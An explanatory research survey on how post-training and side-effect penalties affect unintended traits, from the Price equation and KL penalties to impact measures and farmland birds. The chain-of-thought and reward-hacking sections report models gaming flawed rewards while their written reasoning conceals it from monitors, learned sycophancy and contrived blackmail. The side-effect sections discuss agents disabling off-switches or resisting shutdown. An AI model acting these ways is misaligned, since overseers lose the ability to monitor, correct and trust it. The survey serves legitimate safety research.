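Breeders can estimate how selection on one trait will change another. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a similar rule for language models. A trait, in their terms, is any property that someone can score in an answer, such as whether it contains a joke. If a training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor *w*, then

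change in the average trait = covariance of *w* and the trait

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a joke, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of these answers by 1.2 and that of every other answer by 0.95. Jokes then appear in 24% of answers. The increase is the same whether the grader liked the jokes or the joking answers happened to be correct more often.

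This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. It has a second term for traits whose score changes as the model changes. That term is zero for any trait visible in the answer, such as whether it contains a joke, because the same answer gets the same score however the model changes.

Soubki and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial model that chose among 16 answers to each of 512 questions. The reward depended on a hidden quality, which was correlated with a trait that was not itself rewarded. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A trait that none of the answers had could not spread.

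They also trained a small language model on school maths problems and tracked 15 patterns of activity inside it. The five that correlated most positively with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, and the five that correlated most negatively grew weaker. The other five, which were uncorrelated with correct answers, ended close to where they began. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of 20 training steps, although accuracy kept improving after that.

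The equation explains a change after it has happened but doesn't predict the next one, because *w* depends on what the training step does. Breeders have a similar problem when selection alters the genetic correlations they rely on. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Abilities that survive further training

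Training a model on a new task can make it lose abilities it already had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, repeating the training dozens of times with different settings. To measure forgetting, they gave the language models six unrelated tests, including general knowledge and programming, and tested whether the robot could still open and close drawers.

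With reinforcement learning, earlier abilities stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill on the new task but weakened earlier abilities. The loss was worst for maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop in earlier abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. Most tasks have many correct solutions, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to settle on one close to what it already does. To illustrate this, they took a small network that could recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing and trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. They accepted any even digit as a correct label for an even digit.

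In a task where any even digit is a correct label for a picture of an even digit, a network might initially label a picture of a 4 as "4" 60% of the time, "6" 20% and "9" 20%. Reinforcement learning can reach full marks by eliminating the "9" labels and keeping the other two in proportion, at 75% and 25%. Supervised fine-tuning might use examples that label every even digit "0". Those labels are also correct, but learning them means abandoning all the labels the network previously gave the 4.

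The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. In the small network, the KL divergence between the starting and final models on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the parameters accounted for only 34 to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

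If closeness to the starting model determines how much is forgotten, supervised fine-tuning should do as well as reinforcement learning when its examples stay close to that model's outputs. For the digits, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of fully correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

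The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. They compared two methods that used the model's own answers with two that used outside answers, and only the first two preserved the model's abilities. Each pair included one method that used wrong answers and one that did not, so learning from wrong answers does not seem to explain the difference.

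This is strong evidence for models of moderate size, but Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models or why a bigger shift on one task disrupts another. They also checked only abilities that somebody has written a test for, so other abilities could disappear unnoticed.

### The price of moving away from the start

AI developers often reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. They use it to keep training stable and to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward, and they have noticed that it also reduces forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues left this penalty out, so their models stayed close to the starting model because of the training method alone.

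A short calculation shows what the penalty does to unvalued features. Suppose that training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

If two answers earn the same reward, training preserves the ratio of their probabilities. A trait that is uncorrelated with the reward therefore does not change. In farming, by contrast, nothing keeps a neutral feature constant, so it may drift.

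A trait that does correlate with reward will change, by an amount that depends on β. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and these earn 0.1 more reward than the rest.

| Strength of penalty (β) | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 99% |

When the penalty is weak, a slight advantage in reward pushes the trait almost to its limit, much as Russell predicted for omitted variables. A strong penalty prevents this but also limits the improvement developers want. Real training only approximates the formula, because changing the parameters to make one answer more likely also changes the probability of others.

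The penalty also preserves the starting model's behavior, good or bad. If that model flattered users in 90% of its answers, and flattery did not affect the reward, the trained model would also flatter them in 90% of its answers.

### Are models' answers becoming more alike?

Developers often train models by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Each rating applies to a single answer, so it doesn't measure variety across answers. If a metaphor comparing time to a river scores slightly better than the alternatives, it can crowd them out when the penalty for departing from the original model is weak.

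Many models give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. Their paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, gives detailed results for 25 models. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

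Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too weak a baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32% still had a similarity score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains after a fairer comparison.

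They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the rest included sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and glaciers. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also write about rivers.

These results show that models give similar answers more clearly than they show why. To attribute the similarity to preference training, we would have to compare models before and after that training. Jiang and colleagues consider the cause unclear and suggest that different companies may use overlapping data or train on text from one another's models. Their study does offer indirect evidence about rewards. They had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, and found that automatic graders matched these judgements less well where people disagreed. A grader built on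 the assumption that there is a single best answer will not reward a model for offering several good ones.

The lost variety may be easy to recover. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the wording of a request reliably produced more varied answers, which suggests that the other answers had become rare but had not disappeared. Jiang and colleagues would still prefer to change the training, so that users don't have to ask for variety.

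### Does written reasoning stay informative?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers value this text because they can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but they usually reward only the final answer. A model can then earn the reward even if its written reasoning does not describe what it is doing.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested what happens when the reward for the answer is wrong, using three tasks: staying within a word limit, comparing two texts fairly and writing correct programs. For each of three models, they trained one copy with the correct reward and one with a flawed reward that favoured something else, such as going over the limit. The copies trained with the flawed reward did what that reward favoured in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for the others. A second AI,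 which read the reasoning to check for this, flagged only 18% of these cases. The reasoning mostly kept discussing the task as stated or shrank to very little.

They then had an AI infer from the answers and scores what the reward favoured, and added that description to the questions during training. The reasoning became more open, and detection improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The flaws in the rewards were unusually severe in this experiment, since one reward was the exact opposite of the instructions, so a grader that is only occasionally wrong might do less damage.

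Another danger is that a model may disclose fewer of its exploits of the reward when graders can see its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document in which the company examined a small training run of this kind. The share of exploits that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the graders could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

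The two results differ on how informative a model's reasoning is when only its answer is rewarded. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mainly discuss what is in the question, and their questions did not reveal the flaw. Google's model may have come across exploits while working on the task, which would have given it more to mention in its reasoning.

Google's result also shows that adding a feature to the target can damage that feature, just as paying farmers for their own dove counts can make the counts unreliable. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally let graders see models' reasoning in some of their training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, which included evidence that the accident had not made monitoring less effective.

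Factors other than reward also affect how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two indirect measures of this through a model's development: how well it can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what the reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also do more without written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

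Training preserves written reasoning partly because it helps a model reach the right answer. If better models need it less, training may stop preserving it, much as farmers could keep chickens out of the sun once vitamin D was added to their feed.

The evidence is mixed on how training affects models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this control fell quickly with more training after pretraining, but its November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it. The earlier result came partly from two families of openly available models, so differences between models or training methods might explain the conflict.

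### Flattery that nobody rewarded

Soubki and colleagues also showed how a reward for correct answers can teach a model to agree with its user. They gave a very small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint that someone had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and one run had no hints. Each run had 100 training steps, with 16 new questions per step and eight answers per question.

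They then tested each model on 512 questions, asking each question twice with a different wrong hint each time. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, switching answers when the hint changed. Models trained with less accurate hints, or none, hardly responded to them. The Price equation predicted the change in hint-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

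The dividing line makes sense because guessing among four options gives the right answer 25% of the time, so a hint with the same accuracy adds nothing. A hint that is right 90% of the time is a much easier route to reward than learning arithmetic. Following hints therefore helped the model earn reward during training, and became harmful only when the hints were wrong.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for each unwanted trait from the reward. That should help once somebody has noticed the trait, just as adding fertility to the selection index helped dairy cows.

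### When a model learns to exploit its tests

Soubki and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study, led by Monte MacDiarmid, as showing that exploiting flawed rewards in training can lead a model to misbehave more broadly, in ways that were not part of the task. They propose that the spread of unrewarded traits can also cause this. Dishonest shortcuts and dishonest replies might both become more common if training favours answers that share something with each.

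Researchers disagree about how general such effects are. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about pleasing its grader rather than doing the intended task. They took versions of a model from different stages of training and used invented documents to teach each one what its grader liked and what some other authority, such as users or the law, liked. Then they measured whose preferences the model followed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) replicated the test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find that reinforcement learning made it favor its grader's preferences. The replication was a small course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not have this effect in every model.

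### Goblins

One well-documented by-product of a commercial model's training is ChatGPT's increased use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced much of ChatGPT's mention of goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality meant to be playful. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. When investigators compared answers to the same tasks, the reward for nerdiness gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to those that didn't in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

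The habit also spread to answers that this reward never scored. As the model mentioned creatures more often in training with the Nerdy instructions, its mentions of them rose by almost the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI had also used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which passed the habit from one round of training to the next. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had increased too, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

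OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to discourage mentions of goblins.

Filtering the training data may not always remove a trait that one model inherits from another. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had acquired through supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Much of the cause was the older model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of questions, removing the questions and their answers from the training data left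 both traits in place, but keeping the questions and having a different model answer them made the traits disappear.

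## How do side-effect measures try to protect unlisted features?

A side-effect measure scores how much an agent changes the world beyond its task, whatever the change is. Designers subtract this score from the agent's reward. The penalty is meant to protect even features nobody has thought about, so designers don't have to list everything they want to preserve. By contrast, OpenAI could act against ChatGPT's goblins only after somebody had noticed them.

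A list of every feature an agent should leave alone would have no obvious end. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, compare the difficulty with the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged. Describing the task is easier, because the designers had it in mind when they built the agent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that side effects may have more in common than tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot do different work, but both should avoid knocking over the furniture. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their theorems about omitted features as a reason to limit an agent's impact in general.

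### Compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split every such measure into a baseline, which is the state used for comparison, and a way of scoring how far the actual state deviates from it. The agent then receives

task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

where β is the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't break the eggs. With a penalty, a large enough reward for the omelette justifies the eggs, but saving two seconds doesn't justify breaking a vase.

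Suppose a robot has to cross a room. A vase stands on the shortest route, and a box blocks a gap that the robot must pass through. The robot can push the box but not pull it. The quickest way is to push the box into a corner, where the robot can never move it again. With one extra step, the robot can push it against a wall instead and still be able to slide it along the wall afterwards.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the room as the robot found it. Breaking the vase then counts as a deviation, but so does any change other people make. If the vase's owner comes to take it home, the robot has a reason to stop them.

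The inaction baseline is the room as it would be now if the robot had done nothing. The owner would have taken the vase anyway, so the robot has no reason to stop them. But suppose the vase is on a conveyor belt, about to fall off the end, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot can collect its reward and then remove the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

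In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a stepwise inaction baseline to prevent a robot from taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then putting it back. At each step, the robot compares acting with doing nothing for that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back would bring a new penalty.

However, comparing single steps misses delayed damage. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it falls, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the robot is not penalized. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen later if the robot acts and if it does nothing, then compare the two outcomes.

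### Relative reachability

The deviation score matters as much as the baseline. The vase can be intact or broken, and the box can be in the gap, in the corner or at one of two places along the wall, so the room has eight possible states if we ignore the robot's position. At the start, the robot could reach all eight. The table compares three ways of scoring the robot's possible actions, with the starting state as the baseline.

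| Outcome | Objects changed | Unreachability | States still reachable | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box by the wall, vase intact | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Box by the wall, vase broken | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.625 |
| Box in the corner, vase intact | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Box in the corner, vase broken | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

A count of changed objects is the same whether a box is by the wall or in the corner. Unreachability is 1 if the robot can't restore the baseline and 0 if it can. Here the robot can never get the box back into the gap, so it receives the full penalty as soon as it moves the box. Breaking the vase after that adds no further penalty.

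Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the average loss of access to possible states:

(1 / *N*) × sum over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

*N* is the number of states, and *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 otherwise. With the box by the wall and the vase intact, the robot has lost access to two of the eight states, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. In another version, *R* gets smaller as the number of steps from *x* to *s* increases, so the agent is also penalized for making a state slower to reach.

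Under this score, the wall is better than the corner and an intact vase is better than a broken one. But a robot that has already done serious damage has less reason to avoid doing more. Breaking the vase adds 0.375 when the box is by the wall but only 0.125 when it is in the corner, because there are fewer states left to lose.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure what the agent could achieve instead of counting states. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent does not have to pursue. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* now and then did its best to achieve that goal. The penalty for an action is

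sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / sum over *i* of *Q*ᵢ(nothing)

multiplied by a weight λ, which plays the same part as β.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase, to have the box in the gap and to have it at the far end of the wall. If the robot does nothing, its values for these goals are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 2. The penalty before weighting is the total change in these values divided by that sum. Pushing the box into the corner changes the values to 0.8, 0 and 0. The total change is 1.2, so the penalty is 0.6. Pushing the box against the wall changes them to 0.8, 0 and 0.8. The changes are 0, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, so the penalty is 0.4.

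The robot is penalized for the last 0.2 even though it has become *more* able to achieve that goal. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because of cases like an off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing afterwards. If it disables the switch, it gains the ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also gives the agent less reason to make improvements that people would welcome.

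In the experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect they were testing for. They had expected to need an enormous number if the goals were unrelated. Their explanation is that very different goals often depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue a few of them usually stays able to do what its designers really wanted.

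### Tests in gridworlds

Researchers first tried these measures in gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. Turner and colleagues used five, each testing for a different unwanted behavior: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
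|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

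The failures come more from the baseline and whether gains count than from the difference between states and goals. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains. Krakovna and colleagues compared many combinations in their own gridworlds and found that, with the stepwise baseline, both measures avoided interference, offsetting and trapping the box. The unreachability measure failed the box test with every baseline.

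These rooms had at most dozens of states, and their designers built them to expose particular mistakes. Passing one of these tests is good evidence that a measure removes one bad incentive, but it doesn't show that the measure would work in a larger world.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offered a harder test, based on John Conway's Game of Life. Each square of a grid is alive or dead, and the number of living neighbours determines whether it will be alive at the next step. Simple patterns can grow in complicated ways, so a small disturbance may spread. The agent earns points for building some patterns or removing others. Fragile green patterns lie in between and do not affect the reward.

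Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent. The score is roughly how much moving it would take to turn one arrangement into the other, so an agent that disturbs nothing scores zero. They warn against training on this score, since an agent that learned to protect green cells would not have learned to avoid side effects in general.

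Early in training, agents trained only for points came to cause 30 to 50% less damage as they learned to concentrate on the task. After that, they became more skilled but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It made agents somewhat safer on still boards but backfired on boards with "spawners", squares that keep producing new life at random, because it gave agents a reason to destroy the spawners to keep the board unchanged.

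In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, where a level can have billions of states. They trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number, and the single auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares the results with those of the same training algorithm without a penalty.

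| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, a penalty increased the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent towards useful behaviour during training, which would not help an agent that was already optimal. The simple starting-state penalty often prevented more damage on the three tasks without spawners, but it reduced the reward more. With spawners, it usually left the agent with no reward.

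Most of these agents took their final test on the levels they had trained on. In an experiment on the easiest building task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but the penalty still helped at every number tried.

### How heavy should the penalty be?

The crossing robot shows why the weight is hard to choose. Suppose the robot loses one point per step and the careful route takes ten steps. Leaving the box in the corner saves one step, and breaking the vase saves two. If the robot also loses β times its relative reachability score once, at the end, it takes the careful route only if β is above about 5.3. With a smaller β, it does better by breaking the vase.

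If reaching the goal earns 50 points, the careful route is worth 40 − 0.25β, which stays positive until β reaches 160, so the designers have a wide range of weights to choose from. If the goal earns only 11 points, the careful route is worth 1 − 0.25β, and once β exceeds 4 the robot will stay where it is rather than take that route. As the designers lower β from a high value, this robot goes straight from doing nothing to breaking the vase, and no weight makes it do the job carefully.

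In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object to the usual way of tuning the penalty weight, λ, which is to start high and reduce it until the agent does something useful. A designer who reduces λ in fixed steps can skip a good value even where one exists. Turner and colleagues were more hopeful about this procedure after their gridworld experiments, though their agents stopped finishing the task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal earned one point but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and incurred a penalty of λ. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

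In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues' agent became more cautious as they raised the weight and eventually stopped moving.

### Which changes count?

Even a general penalty on change can't protect a vase that is missing from the robot's description of the room. If the description includes the vase and a cobweb, destroying the cobweb incurs the same penalty as breaking the vase, because either one halves the number of states the robot can still reach. Treating all states equally is a judgement about what matters, and few people would agree with it.

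A more detailed description of the world doesn't necessarily improve a side-effect measure. Lindner and colleagues discuss chaotic environments, where any movement eventually alters details such as the exact pattern of the weather. An agent that could predict these effects would expect every action to cause a large deviation, so it would do nothing. If designers lowered the penalty's weight enough for the agent to act, the penalty might no longer stop it from causing a hurricane. Coarser descriptions reduce this problem but can hide damage. Lindner and colleagues also suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, instead of two particular futures. Small changes that could have gone either way would then mostly cancel out.

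In one example, an AI running a chemical plant chooses among reactions that make the same product with different wastes, and it is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight can't fix this, because the penalty measures the waste's mass rather than its harm. The AI would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so without hindering its task.

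Designers can respond by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what they care about, or by giving some states more weight than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback. Either method should improve the penalty, but it brings back some of the work of listing what matters, which the measure was supposed to avoid. For example, a designer may have to specify that poison matters more than oxygen.

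### Rewarding future tasks

The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2020 with a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for this predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot has no reason to go back and close the door. Under the ordinary inaction baseline it would close the door, because the vase would have survived if the robot had stayed at home.

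It is sometimes right for an agent to undo its own actions. Lindner and colleagues distinguish effects the task was meant to achieve, such as a rescued vase, from effects of the steps along the way, such as an open door. A good baseline would protect the intended effects and let the agent reverse the others. The researchers suggest using a map of causes and effects to tell the two kinds apart, but only for tasks with a definite end.

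Krakovna and colleagues approach the problem by asking why side effects matter. Their answer is that people may want the agent to do something else later in the same place, and a broken vase can't hold flowers. They add a bonus for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. With no randomness, the bonus for each task is proportional to

min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

Here *n* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the task from its present state, and *m* is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far. γ is slightly below 1, so tasks that need more steps give less reward. The agent receives the average over all tasks, multiplied by a weight.

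Suppose γ is 0.9 and the future task is to pick up the vase. If the vase is three steps away whether the agent acts or does nothing, the bonus is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the agent breaks the vase, the task becomes impossible and the bonus falls to zero. If the agent brings the vase closer, the bonus stays at 0.73, because doing nothing would still have left it three steps away. If the vase's owner was going to take it home anyway, the bonus is zero whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by keeping the vase.

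One gridworld is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Without the comparison to doing nothing, the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode, which kept future tasks involving sushi possible. With the comparison, it left the sushi alone. In a puzzle where the agent had to collect two coins without trapping two boxes, agents with no bonus trapped both boxes, and agents with the future-task bonus trapped neither. A bonus for being able to return to the starting state did not help, because collecting a coin made that impossible.

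With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural network that estimated the bonus reduced side effects from three per episode to about one.

Because this method uses the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent may still undo its task after collecting the reward. Lindner and colleagues report that Krakovna and colleagues proposed preventing this by rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues think this creates new problems. Some tasks have no final state, and a large reward for completion may outweigh the harm that completion causes. An agent that keeps earning reward for a finished task also has a reason to avoid being switched off.

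The choice of future tasks raises the same difficulty as the choice of states. Krakovna and colleagues treated every possible goal state as equally likely to be the next task, although people are more likely to want flowers in the vase than a box in the corner. They suggest that the agent could learn from people which tasks are likely.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Exact versions of these measures are impractical for a language model that edits software or browses the web, because nobody can count the states it might reach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals of attainable utility preservation with overseers, which can be smaller models or simple automatic checks. Each overseer scores the actions the agent is considering and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total difference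 between its scores and the default's.

The weight rises after each harmful action the agent takes and falls slightly after each harmless one. If the designers will tolerate harm in 5% of actions, one harmful action raises the weight as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below the chosen limit if a heavy enough penalty always makes the agent choose the default and the default is safe.

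Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that records ethical violations. Violations fell substantially while the agent still scored well in the games. In both tests, the rate of violations closely matched the limit they had set.

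This is a good way to choose a weight, but it works only if somebody or something recognizes harm after it happens. Damage to a feature that nobody checks would not raise the weight, although an overseer might still happen to object to the action that caused it.

### Limiting optimization instead

Another approach makes the agent optimize less instead of measuring its side effects. Cross and colleagues conclude from their theorems that designers should limit optimization pressure, and they give quantilizers as an example. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the best fraction *q* of its possible actions instead of always taking the best one.

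Suppose a robot can choose from 1,000 plans, and only the ten highest-scoring plans break the vase. A maximizer always breaks it. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it breaks the vase 10% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of all plans is harmful, the chance of harm is at most *p* / *q*, because harmful plans can't make up more than that share of the top group. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why.

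The protection is weaker than it may sound. With *q* = 1%, the robot in this example would break a vase every time, so designers who want better performance have to accept more risk. Repetition adds to the risk, since a robot that takes a 10% risk in each of ten rooms has a 65% chance of breaking at least one vase. Krakovna and colleagues likewise object in their 2020 paper that a quantilizer will still choose harmful actions some of the time. The method also assumes that most of the available plans are harmless.

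Designers can also stop optimizing early. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation of a recommendation system, utility rose before it fell, so stopping at the right moment would have kept the gains. Neth proposes "chill optimization", in which people optimize the best proxy they can build, stop if things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy and begin again. He cites a 2024 paper by Karwowski and colleagues that suggests a similar strategy for reinforcement learning.

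His example with happiness and beauty shows how much utility this could preserve. Starting with 3 units of each, an optimizer that aims only for happiness can first use the spare resources, which raises happiness to about 3.58 and total utility to 6.58. After that, each gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty, so total utility falls. Stopping the optimizer at that point would keep the total close to the best possible 6.64, while letting it continue would bring the total down to 4.25.

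People don't need to measure utility exactly to decide when to switch off an AI, but they must be able to tell whether it is rising or falling. Neth thinks this is often hard, because the harm may be delayed or may affect something nobody can measure. Utility may also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, while the AI is doing good. The plan also fails if the AI resists being switched off, although Neth thinks that problem is arguably easier to solve than designing the right proxy for every situation.

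## How would side-effect measures have judged modern farming?

Farmland is a harder test for side-effect measures than gridworlds and games, because it changed over decades and people noticed many of the losses only afterwards. Applying the measures to farmland is this report's own exercise, and it uses invented numbers where the historical record has none. Governments have made builders pay for damage to nature, and the results show how similar rules work in practice.

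### A decline too slow to penalize

Britain's farmland bird index fell by 62% between 1970 and 2024, which is equivalent to a steady decline of about 1.8% a year, compounded. Suppose a rule penalized an optimizer only when the index fell by more than 2% from one year to the next. That steady decline would never trigger the penalty, and the rule would permit a total fall of up to 66% over the same period.

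The actual decline was uneven, and the latest five-year fall was 11%, an average of 2.3% a year, so the rule would have penalized some years. But bird numbers also vary with the weather, and Defra advises against relying heavily on year-to-year changes. To avoid false alarms after cold winters, a designer would have to tolerate larger annual falls, which would leave more of the long decline unpenalized.

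Defra's categories have a similar weakness. A species counts as showing "little change" if its average yearly trend would reduce its population by less than a quarter over 25 years. Defra acknowledges that such a species may lose close to half its population over 50 years.

A penalty with no tolerance would apply to every loss, however slow. It would still fail to prevent the decline if each year's changes in farming added more profit than the penalty subtracted, because the optimizer would then make the changes in all 54 years.

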